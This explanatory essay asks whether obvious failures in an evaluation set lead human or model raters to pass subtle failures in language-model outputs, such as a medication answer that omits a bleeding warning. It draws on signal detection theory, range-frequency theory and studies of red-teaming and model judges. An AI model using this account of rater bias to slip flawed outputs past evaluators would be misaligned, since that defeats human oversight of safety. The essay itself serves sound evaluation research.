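# How obvious failures in an evaluation set affect whether raters catch subtle ones

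## What raters do, and what counts as an obvious or a subtle failure

Developers of language models and outside researchers check the models' outputs for harmful, false or deceptive content. Much of this work relies on raters, either people or other models, who read outputs and judge them. An evaluation set is the group of outputs that a rater judges in one job. It often mixes obvious failures with subtle ones, which take care or expertise to spot, and the obvious ones may change how the rater judges the others. If the rater becomes more forgiving, developers will underestimate the subtle failures. The rater may instead become more suspicious, and then may catch more subtle failures but also reject more sound outputs.

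### How raters judge outputs

Many evaluation sets come from red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave and raters decide whether they succeeded. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, had 26 red-teamers write 726 prompts meant to draw out illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. They sent each prompt to four models, and 17 annotators who did not know which model had answered scored the 2,904 responses for harm. Researchers usually summarise such judgements as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that the rater counts as successful.

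Developers also use people's ratings, known as human feedback, to train models to produce more of what raters approved. If raters keep approving answers about medicines that leave out side effects, the model will learn to leave them out.

In the simplest kind of judgement, the rater either passes an output or flags it as a failure. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, had physicians mark each chatbot answer "Acceptable" or "Problematic" and also score it from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Such scales vary a good deal in wording. On Van Doren and Ford's harm scale, 2 means "mildly harmful" and 4 "very harmful", each with a short explanation. The scale for potential harm in *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical answers in several languages, runs in the opposite direction, from 1 for possible death or severe harm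 to 5 for no foreseeable harm.

Turning scores into verdicts requires choosing a cutoff. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied two cutoffs to the same set of 1–5 judgements. The attack success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only the maximum score counted.

A rater can also compare outputs instead of scoring them one by one. A preference pair is two outputs for the same request, and the rater picks the better one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators compared a physician's answer with a chatbot's on 70 real questions about medicines and, without knowing the source of either, recorded which they preferred. The preferred answer may still be poor, because it only has to be better than the other one.

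A model judge is a language model instructed to do the rater's job. A developer might ask one model to score another's medical answers from 1 to 5. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 35 used model judges and 39 used classifiers, programs that sort text into fixed categories such as safe and unsafe. Only 13 used human annotation, often together with an automated method. Human annotation is less common mostly because it is hard to scale. One practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that "human evaluators are really hard to recruit".

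Organisers have to check the work of any rater, and they often do it by mixing in gold items, whose right answers they already know. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar check by a team at Facebook, on posts that might break a rule against bullying. For a subset of posts, the team also collected the judgement of an expert in the written policy and measured the ordinary labellers against it.

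Instructions affect the accuracy of both people and model judges. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators labelled 100 preference pairs using a rubric, a written list of what a good answer must contain. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with model-generated ones. Gemini's accuracy on the same task fell from 83% to 54%. An experiment on how surrounding items affect a rater therefore has to keep the instructions fixed, or it may measure the effect of the rubric instead.

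### An overdose, a missing warning and a sound answer

Suppose a user who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back. Taking the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. One output, the overdose answer, recommends 8,000 mg a day, more than six times the usual over-the-counter limit. Another, the silent answer, gives the correct standard dose and advises taking it with food, but never mentions the bleeding risk. A third, the sound answer, warns about the combination, advises against ibuprofen, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist or doctor for an alternative.

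The overdose answer is an obvious failure, meaning a flawed output that nearly every rater flags when seeing it alone. The silent answer is a subtle failure, meaning a flawed output that many raters pass when seeing it alone. It is flawed by a fixed outside standard, which requires an answer to warn of a dangerous interaction. Both definitions specify that raters see the output alone because otherwise a failure could change from obvious to subtle when its neighbours changed, and there would be no fixed set of subtle failures to study.

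Whether a rater has missed a failure depends on the standard the rating is checked against. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 60 clinical scenarios, in most of which an overcautious answer is itself dangerous. One model, following a detailed protocol written by a physician, marked harmful omissions in 551 responses. The main model judge gave 477 of those (86.6%) a score of zero for omission harm. Gringras traces the gap to the way the judge's rubric scores refusals that refer the patient to other help. Two physicians who applied the same rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, so the zeros don't show that the judge was unable to recognize omissions.

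Answers that leave out important information are common in medicine, at least among the models researchers have tested for this. Across the models in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), most of the severe errors in medical advice were omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5 in Assessing Over-the-Counter Medication Use During Pregnancy*, an old model's answers earned median scores of 5 for both accuracy and safety, but 9% of them had critical safety omissions. Draelos and colleagues tested chatbots from late 2024, and their physicians found important information missing from 18 to 22% of answers. One reply about swollen neck glands listed infections and did not mention cancer. Another recommended gently shaking a child's head to get play dough out of an ear. Only one physician judged each answer, so the data cannot show how many other raters would have accepted either reply, or whether the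 first failure is subtle and the second obvious.

Wan and colleagues come closer to measuring this because they ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs. All eight agreed on 928. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 outputs that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks. Disagreement among evaluators is only a rough proxy for subtlety, and one annotator's labels may be wrong.

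Raters pass subtle failures partly because polish is easier to see than accuracy. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, which let errors through. Expertise gives only limited protection. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered clinical questions on their own and then with a model's advice. Those who had been right at first resisted wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation and 35% of the time when it had one. These physicians were taking advice, not grading it, but a rater who skims a well-referenced answer can make the same mistake.

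### Hits, misses and the flagging threshold

Take a rater who judges 100 outputs like the silent answer and 100 sound ones, with no obvious failures in the set. The counts (invented, but realistic in shape) might look like this:

| | Rater flags | Rater passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 subtle failures | 60 hits | 40 misses |
| 100 sound outputs | 11 false alarms | 89 correct passes |

A hit is a failure the rater flags, a miss is a failure the rater passes, and a false alarm is a sound output the rater flags.

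Psychologists analyse tables like this with signal detection theory, which assumes that every output gives the rater some amount of evidence that something is wrong. That evidence is noisy, so a sound output can sometimes look flawed, and vice versa. The flagging threshold is how much evidence the rater needs before flagging an output. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the rater can tell flawed outputs from sound ones, whatever the threshold. Short formulas give both measures from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) also applies these formulas to language models' decisions.

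A plain accuracy score mixes up how well people can tell two things apart with how readily they say yes. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces they saw earlier. One correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old. The other scores 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of 2.0, so they tell old faces from new equally well, but their overall accuracy is 84% and 74% because the second person says yes on weaker evidence.

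Now suppose that something changes and the medicine rater misses 60 of the 100 subtle failures instead of 40. At least two different changes could produce that number:

| | Subtle failures passed | Sound outputs flagged | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 40 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Higher threshold | 60 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 1.5 |
| Lower sensitivity | 60 of 100 | 23 of 100 | 0.5 |

A rater who catches fewer failures may have raised their threshold for flagging an output, which also lowers false alarms. Or they may have become less sensitive, perhaps from fatigue, so that they confuse sound and flawed outputs more often and false alarms rise. We can only tell which happened by checking how often the rater flags sound outputs. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, make this argument about people who watch for rare signals over long periods. They also warn that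 if false alarms are close to zero at the start, they have no room to fall, so a higher threshold can't be distinguished from lower sensitivity. The same problem applies to rating.

Flagging rates vary a lot between raters even without changes to the evaluation set. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), one reviewer of an AI agent's work flagged critical failures at a rate of 5.0% and a second at 2.0%. Within the same batches, the gap was 2.2 percentage points. Yet the second reviewer gave lower scores on the overall quality index. Since a rater can score harshly but flag few failures, evidence about scores does not necessarily apply to flags.

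Adding obvious failures to an evaluation set can lower a rater's overall miss rate without any change in the rater's judgement. If 100 overdose answers are added, and the rater flags every one while treating the silent answers exactly as before, the rater still misses 40 failures, but the miss rate over all failures drops from 40% to 20%. Bakalar and colleagues describe how bad actors could exploit this on a platform that tried to keep miss rates equal between groups of users. They could flood the platform with easily spotted harassment to lower their group's miss rate, and the platform would then have to loosen its threshold for the rest of the group's posts to make the rates equal again. Finding out whether obvious failures alter judgement therefore requires counting the subtle failures separately.

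### The hypothesis and its three readings

The hypothesis is that raters pass the same subtle failure more often when the evaluation set also contains obvious failures. A test would place the silent answer in two sets, one with overdose answers and one without, and compare how often raters pass it. The set without overdose answers needs other items in their place. If those items are sound outputs, the two sets differ both in the severity of their failures and in failure share, the proportion of items that are failures. If they are additional subtle failures, only the severity differs. The choice matters because raters might well respond to one of these differences and not the other.

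If the pass rate does go up, it may be because raters perceive the missing warning as a smaller flaw after reading a recommendation of 8,000 mg.

Another possibility is that only the rater's use of the scale has changed. The rater thinks the silent answer is as dangerous as before, but gives the overdose a 5 on the harm scale and therefore gives the silent answer a 2 instead of a 3. With a cutoff of 3, the silent answer now passes. In that case, the rater should give the same reply in both sets to a question with a fixed unit, such as how many users in a thousand would come to harm.

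The remaining possibility is that the rater's threshold for flagging has risen. The rater sees how serious the flaw is but doesn't flag it, because they now reserve "Problematic" for failures about as serious as an overdose.

Counts of hits and false alarms cannot show whether a rater's perception has changed or only their threshold for responding. Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, showed this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on the direction of the tails at its ends. They simulated observers who sorted lines of 5 cm and 7 cm into short and long. The illusion made each line look 13% longer or shorter, while the observers' internal cutoff stayed at 6 cm. The standard formulas still gave a shifted threshold and an unchanged d′. According to *Rewarding animals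 based on their subjective percepts*, a shift in a single response curve in animal experiments may likewise come from perception or from the decision.

If the measured threshold rises when obvious failures are present, that would support the hypothesis, but it would not show whether raters are using the scale differently or the flaw actually looks smaller to them. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because better wording on the scale might fix a problem of scale use but would do little for a rater who sees the flaw as smaller.

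### Why the direction is not evident

A mild flaw may look milder next to a severe one. Psychologists call this shift in judgement away from the surrounding items contrast. In *Assimilation and Contrast in Price Evaluations*, Cunha and Shulman (2011) argue that when people are trying to tell products apart, lowering the cheapest product's price makes the others seem more expensive. They expect a different pattern when people are trying to generalise across the products. By the same logic, overdoses in an evaluation set should make a missing warning seem tolerable when raters are trying to tell outputs apart. But raters also generalise to some extent, since they form a view of the model as well as sorting its individual outputs.

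Judgements can also move towards their context, which is called assimilation. The best-known example is anchoring, in which an estimate drifts towards a number the person considered earlier. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports a robust effect in experiments where a change in how people use the response scale could not easily explain it. If harm ratings work like this, a 5 for the overdose answer raises the silent answer's rating, and raters flag the silent answer more often.

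A rater may also have good reason to become more suspicious. Someone who has just read several overdose answers has learned that this model gives dangerous advice, and can sensibly flag the next answer on weaker evidence. With that lower threshold, the rater would catch more of the subtle failures.

Earlier errors do not always affect later judgements. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked and corrected an AI's suggested entries for tables of emissions data. The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven. That task was objective, with the right answer on the page, so the result may not carry over well to judgements of harm, where raters can be swayed more easily.

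## How the mix of failures changes the best threshold for flagging

For a rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the best flagging threshold depends on which kinds of failure the evaluation set contains and how many there are of each. Obvious failures can therefore change whether a careful rater flags a subtle one, such as a missing warning, even if it looks as serious as before. Researchers can use signal detection theory to calculate how far the threshold should move, which helps them distinguish sensible adjustment from error.

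### The formulas

The strength of a rater's evidence that an output is flawed can be represented by a single number, x. The theory usually assumes that x follows a bell curve for each kind of item. The curve for subtle failures is centered at a slightly higher x than the curve for sound outputs, and the two overlap. The rater flags an output when x exceeds a threshold, k.

Nobody can observe x directly, so researchers work backwards from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. They use a function, z, that turns a proportion into a distance along a bell curve, in standard deviations: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity is then

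d′ = z(H) − z(F)

If the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their peaks. The usual measure of the threshold is

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The measure c is the distance from the threshold to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the rater requires more evidence than the midpoint before flagging. For the medicine rater in the earlier example, c starts at 0.5. It rises to 1.0 if the rater raises the threshold and stays at 0.5 if the rater loses sensitivity instead.

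To find the best threshold, compare the heights of the two curves at a given x. The ratio of the heights, known as the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable that amount of evidence is for a failure than for a sound output. The rater should flag when

height of failure curve ÷ height of sound curve > (share of sound outputs ÷ share of failures) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

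With equal shares and equal costs, the right-hand side is 1, and the best threshold is the point where the curves cross. Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, give the solution for unequal shares. If the sound curve has its peak at 0 and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, it is

best k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln(share of sound outputs ÷ share of failures)

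If missing a failure and flagging a sound output are not equally serious, the difference enters as another factor inside the logarithm. Because the logarithm is divided by d′, the mix matters most when failures are hard to see. With five sound outputs for every failure, the best threshold rises by 1.6 if d′ is 1, but by only 0.4 if d′ is 4.

### Replacing subtle failures versus adding obvious ones

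Now let the set contain two kinds of failure. Suppose that sound outputs have their peak at 0, silent answers at 1 and overdose answers at 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. (These numbers are invented.) The rule is the same as before, except that the chance of a failure at each x now comes from two curves. With equal costs, the best threshold is the x at which

(share of subtle) × e^(x − 0.5) + (share of obvious) × e^(4x − 8) = share of sound

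The table gives the solution for three sets, and the last row shows what happens when a rater misjudges the third.

| Set | Sound / subtle / obvious | Threshold | Subtle failures passed | Sound outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No obvious failures | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |
| Obvious failures replace most subtle ones | 50 / 10 / 40 | 1.75 | 77% | 4% |
| Obvious failures added | 50 / 50 / 100 | 0.50 | 31% | 31% |
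| The same, but the rater pictures one kind of failure | 50 / 50 / 100 | 1.13 | 55% | 13% |

When overdose answers replace most of the silent ones, failures still make up half of the set, but the share of silent answers that pass rises from 31% to 77%. Passing them is right if the aim is to make the fewest mistakes. An output with middling evidence is almost always a silent answer or a sound one that looks suspicious, rather than an overdose answer, and sound outputs now outnumber silent answers five to one. A rater who kept the old threshold of 0.5 would make 18 or 19 mistakes per 100 outputs, mostly false alarms, instead of 10.

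The threshold rises here because silent answers were removed, not because overdose answers were added. If the set had only the 50 sound outputs and 10 silent answers, the best threshold would be even higher, at 2.11, and 87% of the silent answers would pass. Adding 40 overdose answers lowers it to 1.75, because a few of them have unusually weak evidence and are worth catching.

For curves like these, adding obvious failures without removing anything makes a failure slightly more likely at every value of x, so the best threshold can only fall. In the example, it falls only from 0.500 to 0.495. If raters pass more subtle failures after someone adds obvious ones, and the costs have not changed, they are not making the best adjustment to the new mix.

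One possible explanation is that the rater doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of failure. In the set with 100 added overdose answers, the evidence averages 3 across the 150 failures. A rater who imagines them as a single bell curve around that average, with the usual width, will set the threshold at 1.13 and pass 55% of the silent answers. Part of this error comes from imagining the failures as more alike than they are. Their actual spread is 1.73 standard deviations, and a rater who imagined a single curve of that width would set the threshold at 0.76 and pass about 40% of the silent answers.

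A rater who learned only their overall accuracy would find it hard to notice the mistake. At the threshold of 1.13, they miss nearly twice as many subtle failures (28 silent answers instead of 15) but raise 6 false alarms instead of 16, so their total rises only from about 31 errors in 200 outputs to 34.

The best threshold also depends on which outputs the obvious failures replace. If 40 overdose answers replaced sound outputs, leaving 10 sound outputs and 50 silent answers, the best threshold would be −1.11. The rater would then pass under 2% of the silent answers and flag 87% of the sound outputs. If an experimenter reports only that a set "contained obvious failures", readers can't tell which way a sensible rater should move the threshold.

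### When misses cost more

Passing 77% of the silent answers is the best policy only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. For the warfarin user, a miss is clearly worse because it could end in serious bleeding, while a false alarm might make someone recheck a sound answer. The next table uses the same set of 50 sound outputs, 10 silent answers and 40 overdose answers, but gives more weight to a miss.

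| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Subtle failures passed | Sound outputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.75 | 77% | 4% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 62% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.49 | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | −0.19 | 12% | 58% |

If missing a silent answer is five times as bad as flagging a sound output, the best threshold returns almost exactly to where it was before the replacement, because the extra weight cancels the five-to-one ratio of sound outputs to silent answers. Giving extra weight only to missed overdose answers moves the threshold much less. Even if missing an overdose answer is twenty times as bad as any other error, the best threshold is 1.18 and 57% of the silent answers still pass. So telling raters that catastrophic advice must never get through is not a good substitute for telling them how much a missing warning matters.

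The best threshold also depends on which mix of failures the rater should adjust to. A red-teaming set may have far more overdose answers, relative to silent ones, than ordinary users would see. A threshold that minimises errors on that set can work poorly for finding out what ordinary users are exposed to.

### What happens when easy and hard blocks alternate

The calculation assumes that raters know the mix and respond to it. Mill, Alves-Pinto and Sumner (2014), in *Decision Criterion Dynamics in Animals Performing an Auditory Detection Task*, tested whether ferrets do. The animals listened for a half-second tone against continuous noise, then licked one water spout for "tone" or another for "no tone". A correct answer earned a few drops of water, so they had feedback on every trial. Blocks with easily heard tones alternated with blocks with faint ones, switching every 24 trials in one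 series and every 8 in the others. Half of the trials in every block had no tone.

If a tone stands for a failure, this is an extreme case of replacement, because obvious failures replace all the subtle ones while the failure share stays at one half. In the worked example, the best threshold for a set of 50 sound outputs and 50 overdose answers is 2. At that threshold, 84% of silent answers would pass if any appeared.

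The trials without a tone were identical in both kinds of block, so any change in false alarms on them must come from the animal's decision and not from the sound. The ferret that provided most of the data made more false alarms in the hard blocks, which means it lowered its threshold when the tones were faint and raised it when they were loud. (Some later sentences in the article give the opposite direction for the false alarms, but its abstract, its opening results and its interpretation of the results agree with this one.) The adjustment took only about one trial.

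To estimate the size of the shift, Mill and colleagues fitted a model in which the threshold depends on the outcome of the previous trial. In the simplest version that fitted well, this ferret's threshold was 9.4 decibels higher after a hit than after a miss, or about 1.5 times the standard deviation of its internal noise. For the other ferret tested in blocks, the difference was 5.1 decibels, or 1.2 standard deviations. Easy blocks produce more hits and hard blocks more misses, so the average threshold becomes higher in easy blocks even if the animal doesn't recognise that the block has changed. This difference between blocks is smaller than the difference between trials that follow a hit and trials that follow a miss. If the first ferret caught, say, 90% of loud tones and 50% of faint ones, the model would put its average threshold about 1.9 decibels (0.3 standard deviations) higher in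 easy blocks.

Only two animals did the alternating task, and the effect was much clearer in one of them. Allowing the threshold to move raised the full model's accuracy in predicting decisions from 67% to 74% for that ferret, and from 80% to 81% for the other animal.

An earlier experiment with more animals gives some support. Alves-Pinto, Sollini and Sumner (2012), in *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics*, kept the tone at one level for a whole session and made it fainter over successive sessions. Four of their five ferrets raised more false alarms when the tones were faint. In other sessions, which mixed loud and faint tones, the animals seemed to use a single threshold that was close to the best one for the mixture but slightly too high. This is evidence against a large one-curve error, at least in animals with two or three months of training and a reward for each correct answer.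 Alves-Pinto and colleagues suggest two reasons for the remaining bias. The ferrets had learned the task on loud tones, for which a high threshold is best. Also, small changes in a threshold that is already near the best one hardly affect the reward, so the animals had little to learn from.

People shift their thresholds in the same direction as the calculation, but more slowly. In *The Dynamics of Experimentally Induced Criterion Shifts*, Brown and Steyvers had students decide within a fraction of a second whether a string of letters was an English word. Some non-words had three altered letters, like UNILIMA, and others had only one, like LIBFARY. The real words always came from the same pool. When the non-words were obvious, students rejected fewer real words by mistake, which means they wanted more evidence before calling something a non-word. This matches the calculation if the non-words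 stand for failures and the real words for sound outputs. In a similar task with rows of arrows, accuracy on the displays that hadn't changed was 4.9 percentage points higher by the end of the easy blocks than by the end of the hard ones.

The students took about 14 trials on average to adjust. In one experiment, Brown and Steyvers announced before each block whether it would be easy or hard and kept the label on the screen, but people still needed about 15 trials, compared with 13 without the warning. In another, the difficulty switched at an unpredictable point within a block. Students began accepting many more non-words as soon as the subtle ones appeared, then gradually fewer as they adjusted their threshold. They were therefore most likely to accept subtle non-words just after a run of obvious ones. Brown, Steyvers and Hemmer later took the same approach to recognition memory in *Modeling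 Experimentally Induced Strategy Shifts*, varying the difficulty by changing the similarity of the lures, the items that people had to reject.

In all the alternating tasks, the experimenters replaced one kind of item with another and kept the shares fixed. Thresholds shifted with the replacement, roughly as they should. The experimenters did not test adding easy items to an unchanged set of hard ones, where any rise in the threshold would be a mistake.

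A rater could in principle avoid this problem by keeping several thresholds. If all the overdose answers came from questions about doses, and all the silent ones from questions about drug combinations, the rater could demand more evidence for one type of question than for the other. Lee and colleagues review the evidence on whether people can do this in visual tasks. Some influential experiments suggested that people hold only one threshold at a time. Studies with better control over the noise in the stimulus have mostly found separate thresholds, although in some of them the thresholds were closer together than they should have been. If text raters behave similarly, obvious failures in one category could still raise the threshold in another, but by less than if raters couldn't tell the categories apart.

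### Two ways to measure a shift that never happened

Anyone who tests this in an evaluation set will be tempted to calculate c for the subtle failures and for the obvious ones and compare them. Within a single set, the comparison is meaningless. There is only one group of sound outputs, so both calculations use the same false-alarm rate, and the formula for c can be rewritten as

c = −z(F) − d′/2

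When a rater applies the same threshold to every answer, a kind of failure that is easier to see has a larger d′ and therefore a lower c. In the worked example, the threshold is fixed at 0.5, and c is 0 for the silent answers and −1.5 for the overdose answers. The values differ because the midpoint from which c is measured shifts with d′, not because the rater demanded more evidence for subtle failures.

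Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Hip fracture or not?*. They asked doctors and medical students to look for hip fractures in sets of 50 X-rays, mainly to compare a set with many fractures to one with few. In the set with 40 fractures and 10 healthy hips, they also calculated c separately for easy, medium and difficult fractures. Because c was highest for the difficult fractures, they concluded that practitioners become more reluctant to report a fracture when the judgement is hard. But all three calculations used the false alarms from the same 10 healthy hips, so any drop in d′ automatically raised c by half as much.

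The published statistics match what this arithmetic predicts. For each pair of difficulty levels, the paper gives a t value, the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty, for both c and d′. The values for c are 4.58, 6.69 and 11.26, and those for d′ are 6.12, 8.93 and 15.05. Each value for c is 75% of the corresponding value for d′. This analysis could not have detected a real change in the threshold between difficulty levels, because healthy hips have no fracture difficulty level. Zhang and colleagues concede that the shift may be "a statistical artifact", though they also suggest that people may use different visual cues for different fractures.

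Comparing false alarms on the same sound outputs between two different sets, as the ferret experiment did, avoids this problem. But Lee and colleagues point out that the false-alarm rate gives the threshold only in units of the rater's noise, so the comparison assumes that this noise is the same in both sets. If a set full of overdose answers made raters skim, their evidence about sound outputs would become noisier, and false alarms could rise even if the threshold didn't change.

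Sensitivity, measured as d′, has a similar weakness because its formula assumes that the curves for failures and sound outputs are equally wide. When failures vary more than sound outputs do, moving the threshold also changes d′, so the rater seems to have become better or worse at the task.

Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, produced this effect with professional airport screeners. In half of the test, the screeners were to work as they normally would. In the other half, they were to call a bag harmless only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Ten of the 31 screeners barely changed how often they rejected bags, and the researchers left them out. These are the averages for the other 21, who knew some of the prohibited items from training and had never seen the rest:

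| | Items found | Harmless bags rejected | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known items, normal instruction | 79% | 9% | 2.25 |
| Known items, stricter instruction | 90% | 25% | 2.01 |
| New items, normal instruction | 58% | 9% | 1.63 |
| New items, stricter instruction | 71% | 25% | 1.27 |

On the face of it, asking screeners to be more careful made them less able to tell dangerous bags from harmless ones. That is hard to believe, since they also took longer over each image. Eye-tracking found no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item. Sterchi and colleagues then used an alternative measure that allows for unequal widths:

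d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the standard deviation of the harmless curve divided by that of the dangerous one. With s set to 0.6, a value taken from earlier studies, the measure barely changed, going from 2.03 to 2.08 for known items and from 1.28 to 1.19 for new ones. In a second experiment, the researchers estimated s directly from the confidence ratings of 122 screeners. The average was 0.54, so the evidence for prohibited items was nearly twice as spread out as the evidence for harmless bags.

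Sterchi and colleagues think the extra spread may arise because some prohibited items are much harder to see than others. An evaluation set that mixes obvious and subtle failures has this property by design. In the set with 100 added overdose answers, the pooled failures have a standard deviation of 1.73, which makes s about 0.58. If the rater's threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.13, the d′ calculated from the pooled failures rises from 1.8 to 2.0. An analyst may conclude that the rater's judgement has improved, even though the rater now passes 55% of the silent answers instead of 31%.

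Calculating d′ for the subtle failures alone avoids this problem in the example, where d′ stays at 1.0. Real subtle failures also vary, so some of the problem may remain. Asking raters how confident they are in each verdict lets researchers estimate s instead of assuming it. Without these ratings, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s at 0.5 next to d′. They warn against treating that value as universal, because s probably moves towards 1 when items are very hard to tell apart. In Brown and Steyvers's word task, models with unequal widths fitted the data hardly any better than those with equal widths.

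## How extreme items change the ratings of milder ones

Raters who score outputs on a severity scale may pass a larger number of subtle failures when obvious ones are added to an otherwise unchanged set, even though the additions give them no good reason to. The scale has no fixed unit, so raters have to decide what deserves a 1 or a 7, and the easiest way is to compare the outputs with each other. Once raters put an answer that recommends an overdose at the top of the scale, they may put one that omits a warning near the bottom.

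### Range and rank

The standard account of this effect is range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci developed in the 1960s. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, states it as a weighted average:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

J is the judgement of an item, from 0 to 1. R is the item's position between the mildest and the most severe items in the set, and F is its rank, counting from the mildest:

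R = (s − min) / (max − min)

F = (rank − 1) / (N − 1)

Here s is the item's severity as the rater perceives it, N is the number of items, and w is the weight of the range. On a seven-point scale, the rating is 1 + 6J. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) reports that the two parts typically get about equal weight, so w is about 0.5.

People tend to spread the scale evenly between the extremes of a set, which gives R. They also tend to use all the categories about equally often, which gives F.

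Parducci proposed the theory as an alternative to Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, which holds that people combine all their relevant experience into a single average and judge each item by how far it lies above or below that average. Both theories predict contrast, since a very severe item raises the average and extends the range. But if only the average mattered, an extreme item would lower the ratings of all the others by the same amount, and rearranging the items without changing their average would have no effect. Parducci included range to explain why ratings spread out or bunch together when the extremes change, and rank to explain why the arrangement of the items in between matters.

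### One extreme output, then five

Suppose a rater scores five outputs with flaws of severity 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and w is 0.5. The flaw of severity 3 is halfway between the extremes and third out of five, so R and F are both 0.5 and its rating is 4.0. Adding an output with a flaw of severity 10 lowers R to 2/9, F to 2/5 and the rating to 2.87. Adding five such outputs instead of one lowers F to 2/9 as well, and the rating to 2.33.

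| Severity of flaw | Rating in the original set | One output of severity 10 added | Five outputs of severity 10 added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.87 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 5.50 | 3.80 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 7.00 | 4.73 | 3.67 |

If a rating of 4 or more means "fail", the flaw of severity 3 fails in the original set and passes in the other two. With five extreme outputs in the set, all the original flaws pass, including the one rated 7 in the original set.

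The first extreme output lowers the rating of the severity 3 flaw by 1.13 points, 0.83 because the range is wider and 0.30 because the flaw's relative rank is lower. The next four extreme outputs don't widen the range further, but they lower the rating by another 0.53 points because they lower the flaw's rank. Since rank depends on how many worse items there are, the theory also applies when the share of failures changes, and Levari has used it to explain why concepts widen when examples of them become rare.

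In a long rating job, a single extreme output lowers the ratings of milder ones almost entirely by widening the range of severity. If the original set had 20 outputs at each level of severity, adding one output of severity 10 would still lower the rating of a severity-3 flaw by 0.85 points, and less than 0.02 points of that drop would come from the change in rank.

These predictions conflict with the best policy for a rater who wants to make the fewest mistakes, especially when obvious failures replace sound outputs. If two outputs of severity 10 replaced those of severity 1 and 2, the flaw of severity 3 would become the mildest in the set and get a rating of 1. A rater trying to minimize mistakes would instead lower the threshold for flagging an output, because so few sound outputs would remain. An experiment with this kind of replacement could show which tendency is stronger.

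Experience should reduce the effect, because in range-frequency theory raters judge each item against relevant examples they remember as well as the other items in the current set. A rater who already has one severity-10 output in mind will rate the severity-3 flaw 2.87 from the start, and seeing another lowers that rating only to 2.67. If the theory is right, people new to red-teaming should shift their ratings more than people who have seen many dangerous answers, though the experienced raters would also rate subtle flaws low in every set.

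### Evidence from salaries, payouts and squares

Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the range part separately from the rank part. They asked 607 people, mostly students, to imagine finding a list of the salaries of 19 equally qualified colleagues and to rate how happy they would be with each salary. Every list included the same 13 salaries between $42,000 and $50,000, at the same ranks. The lowest salary was either $26,000 or $40,000, and the highest was either $52,000 or $70,000. People who saw the higher top salary were less happy with the salaries in the middle, especially the higher ones. This matches the table above, where the flaws closest to the extreme output lose the most points.

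The shifts were smaller than the theory predicts for people with no outside standards, so the drops in the worked example are probably too large as well. Birnbaum and Rouvere think people were saving the ends of the scale for salaries more extreme than any on the list.

Their other experiment kept the lowest and highest salaries the same and changed the ranks. In one list of 22 salaries, $46,000 was ninth from the bottom, and in another it was fourteenth. People rated it higher in the second list, even though the average salary there was slightly higher. Under Helson's theory, people compare a salary with the average, so they should have been less satisfied with $46,000 in the second list.

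A large minority in this experiment did not respond in the expected way. Birnbaum and Rouvere analysed 104 of the 325 participants separately, and 57 of these had given every salary the same rating. Some who chose the lowest rating throughout commented that nobody could live on so little, and some who chose the highest wrote that the salaries were unbelievably good. They rated by their own standards, regardless of the other salaries on the list. A pharmacist who considers any missing interaction warning unacceptable might be just as unaffected by the other items in an evaluation set.

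Parducci tabulates ten comparisons between a set of mostly high values and a set of mostly low ones, drawn from experiments on the size of squares, the sweetness of drinks, the number of dots and other qualities. In every comparison, an item near the middle got a lower rating in the set with mostly high values. The difference ranged from 11% to 42% of the length of the scale, with a median of about 20%, or about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. Most of these qualities are simple physical ones for which people have few firm standards, so raters of medical advice may shift less.

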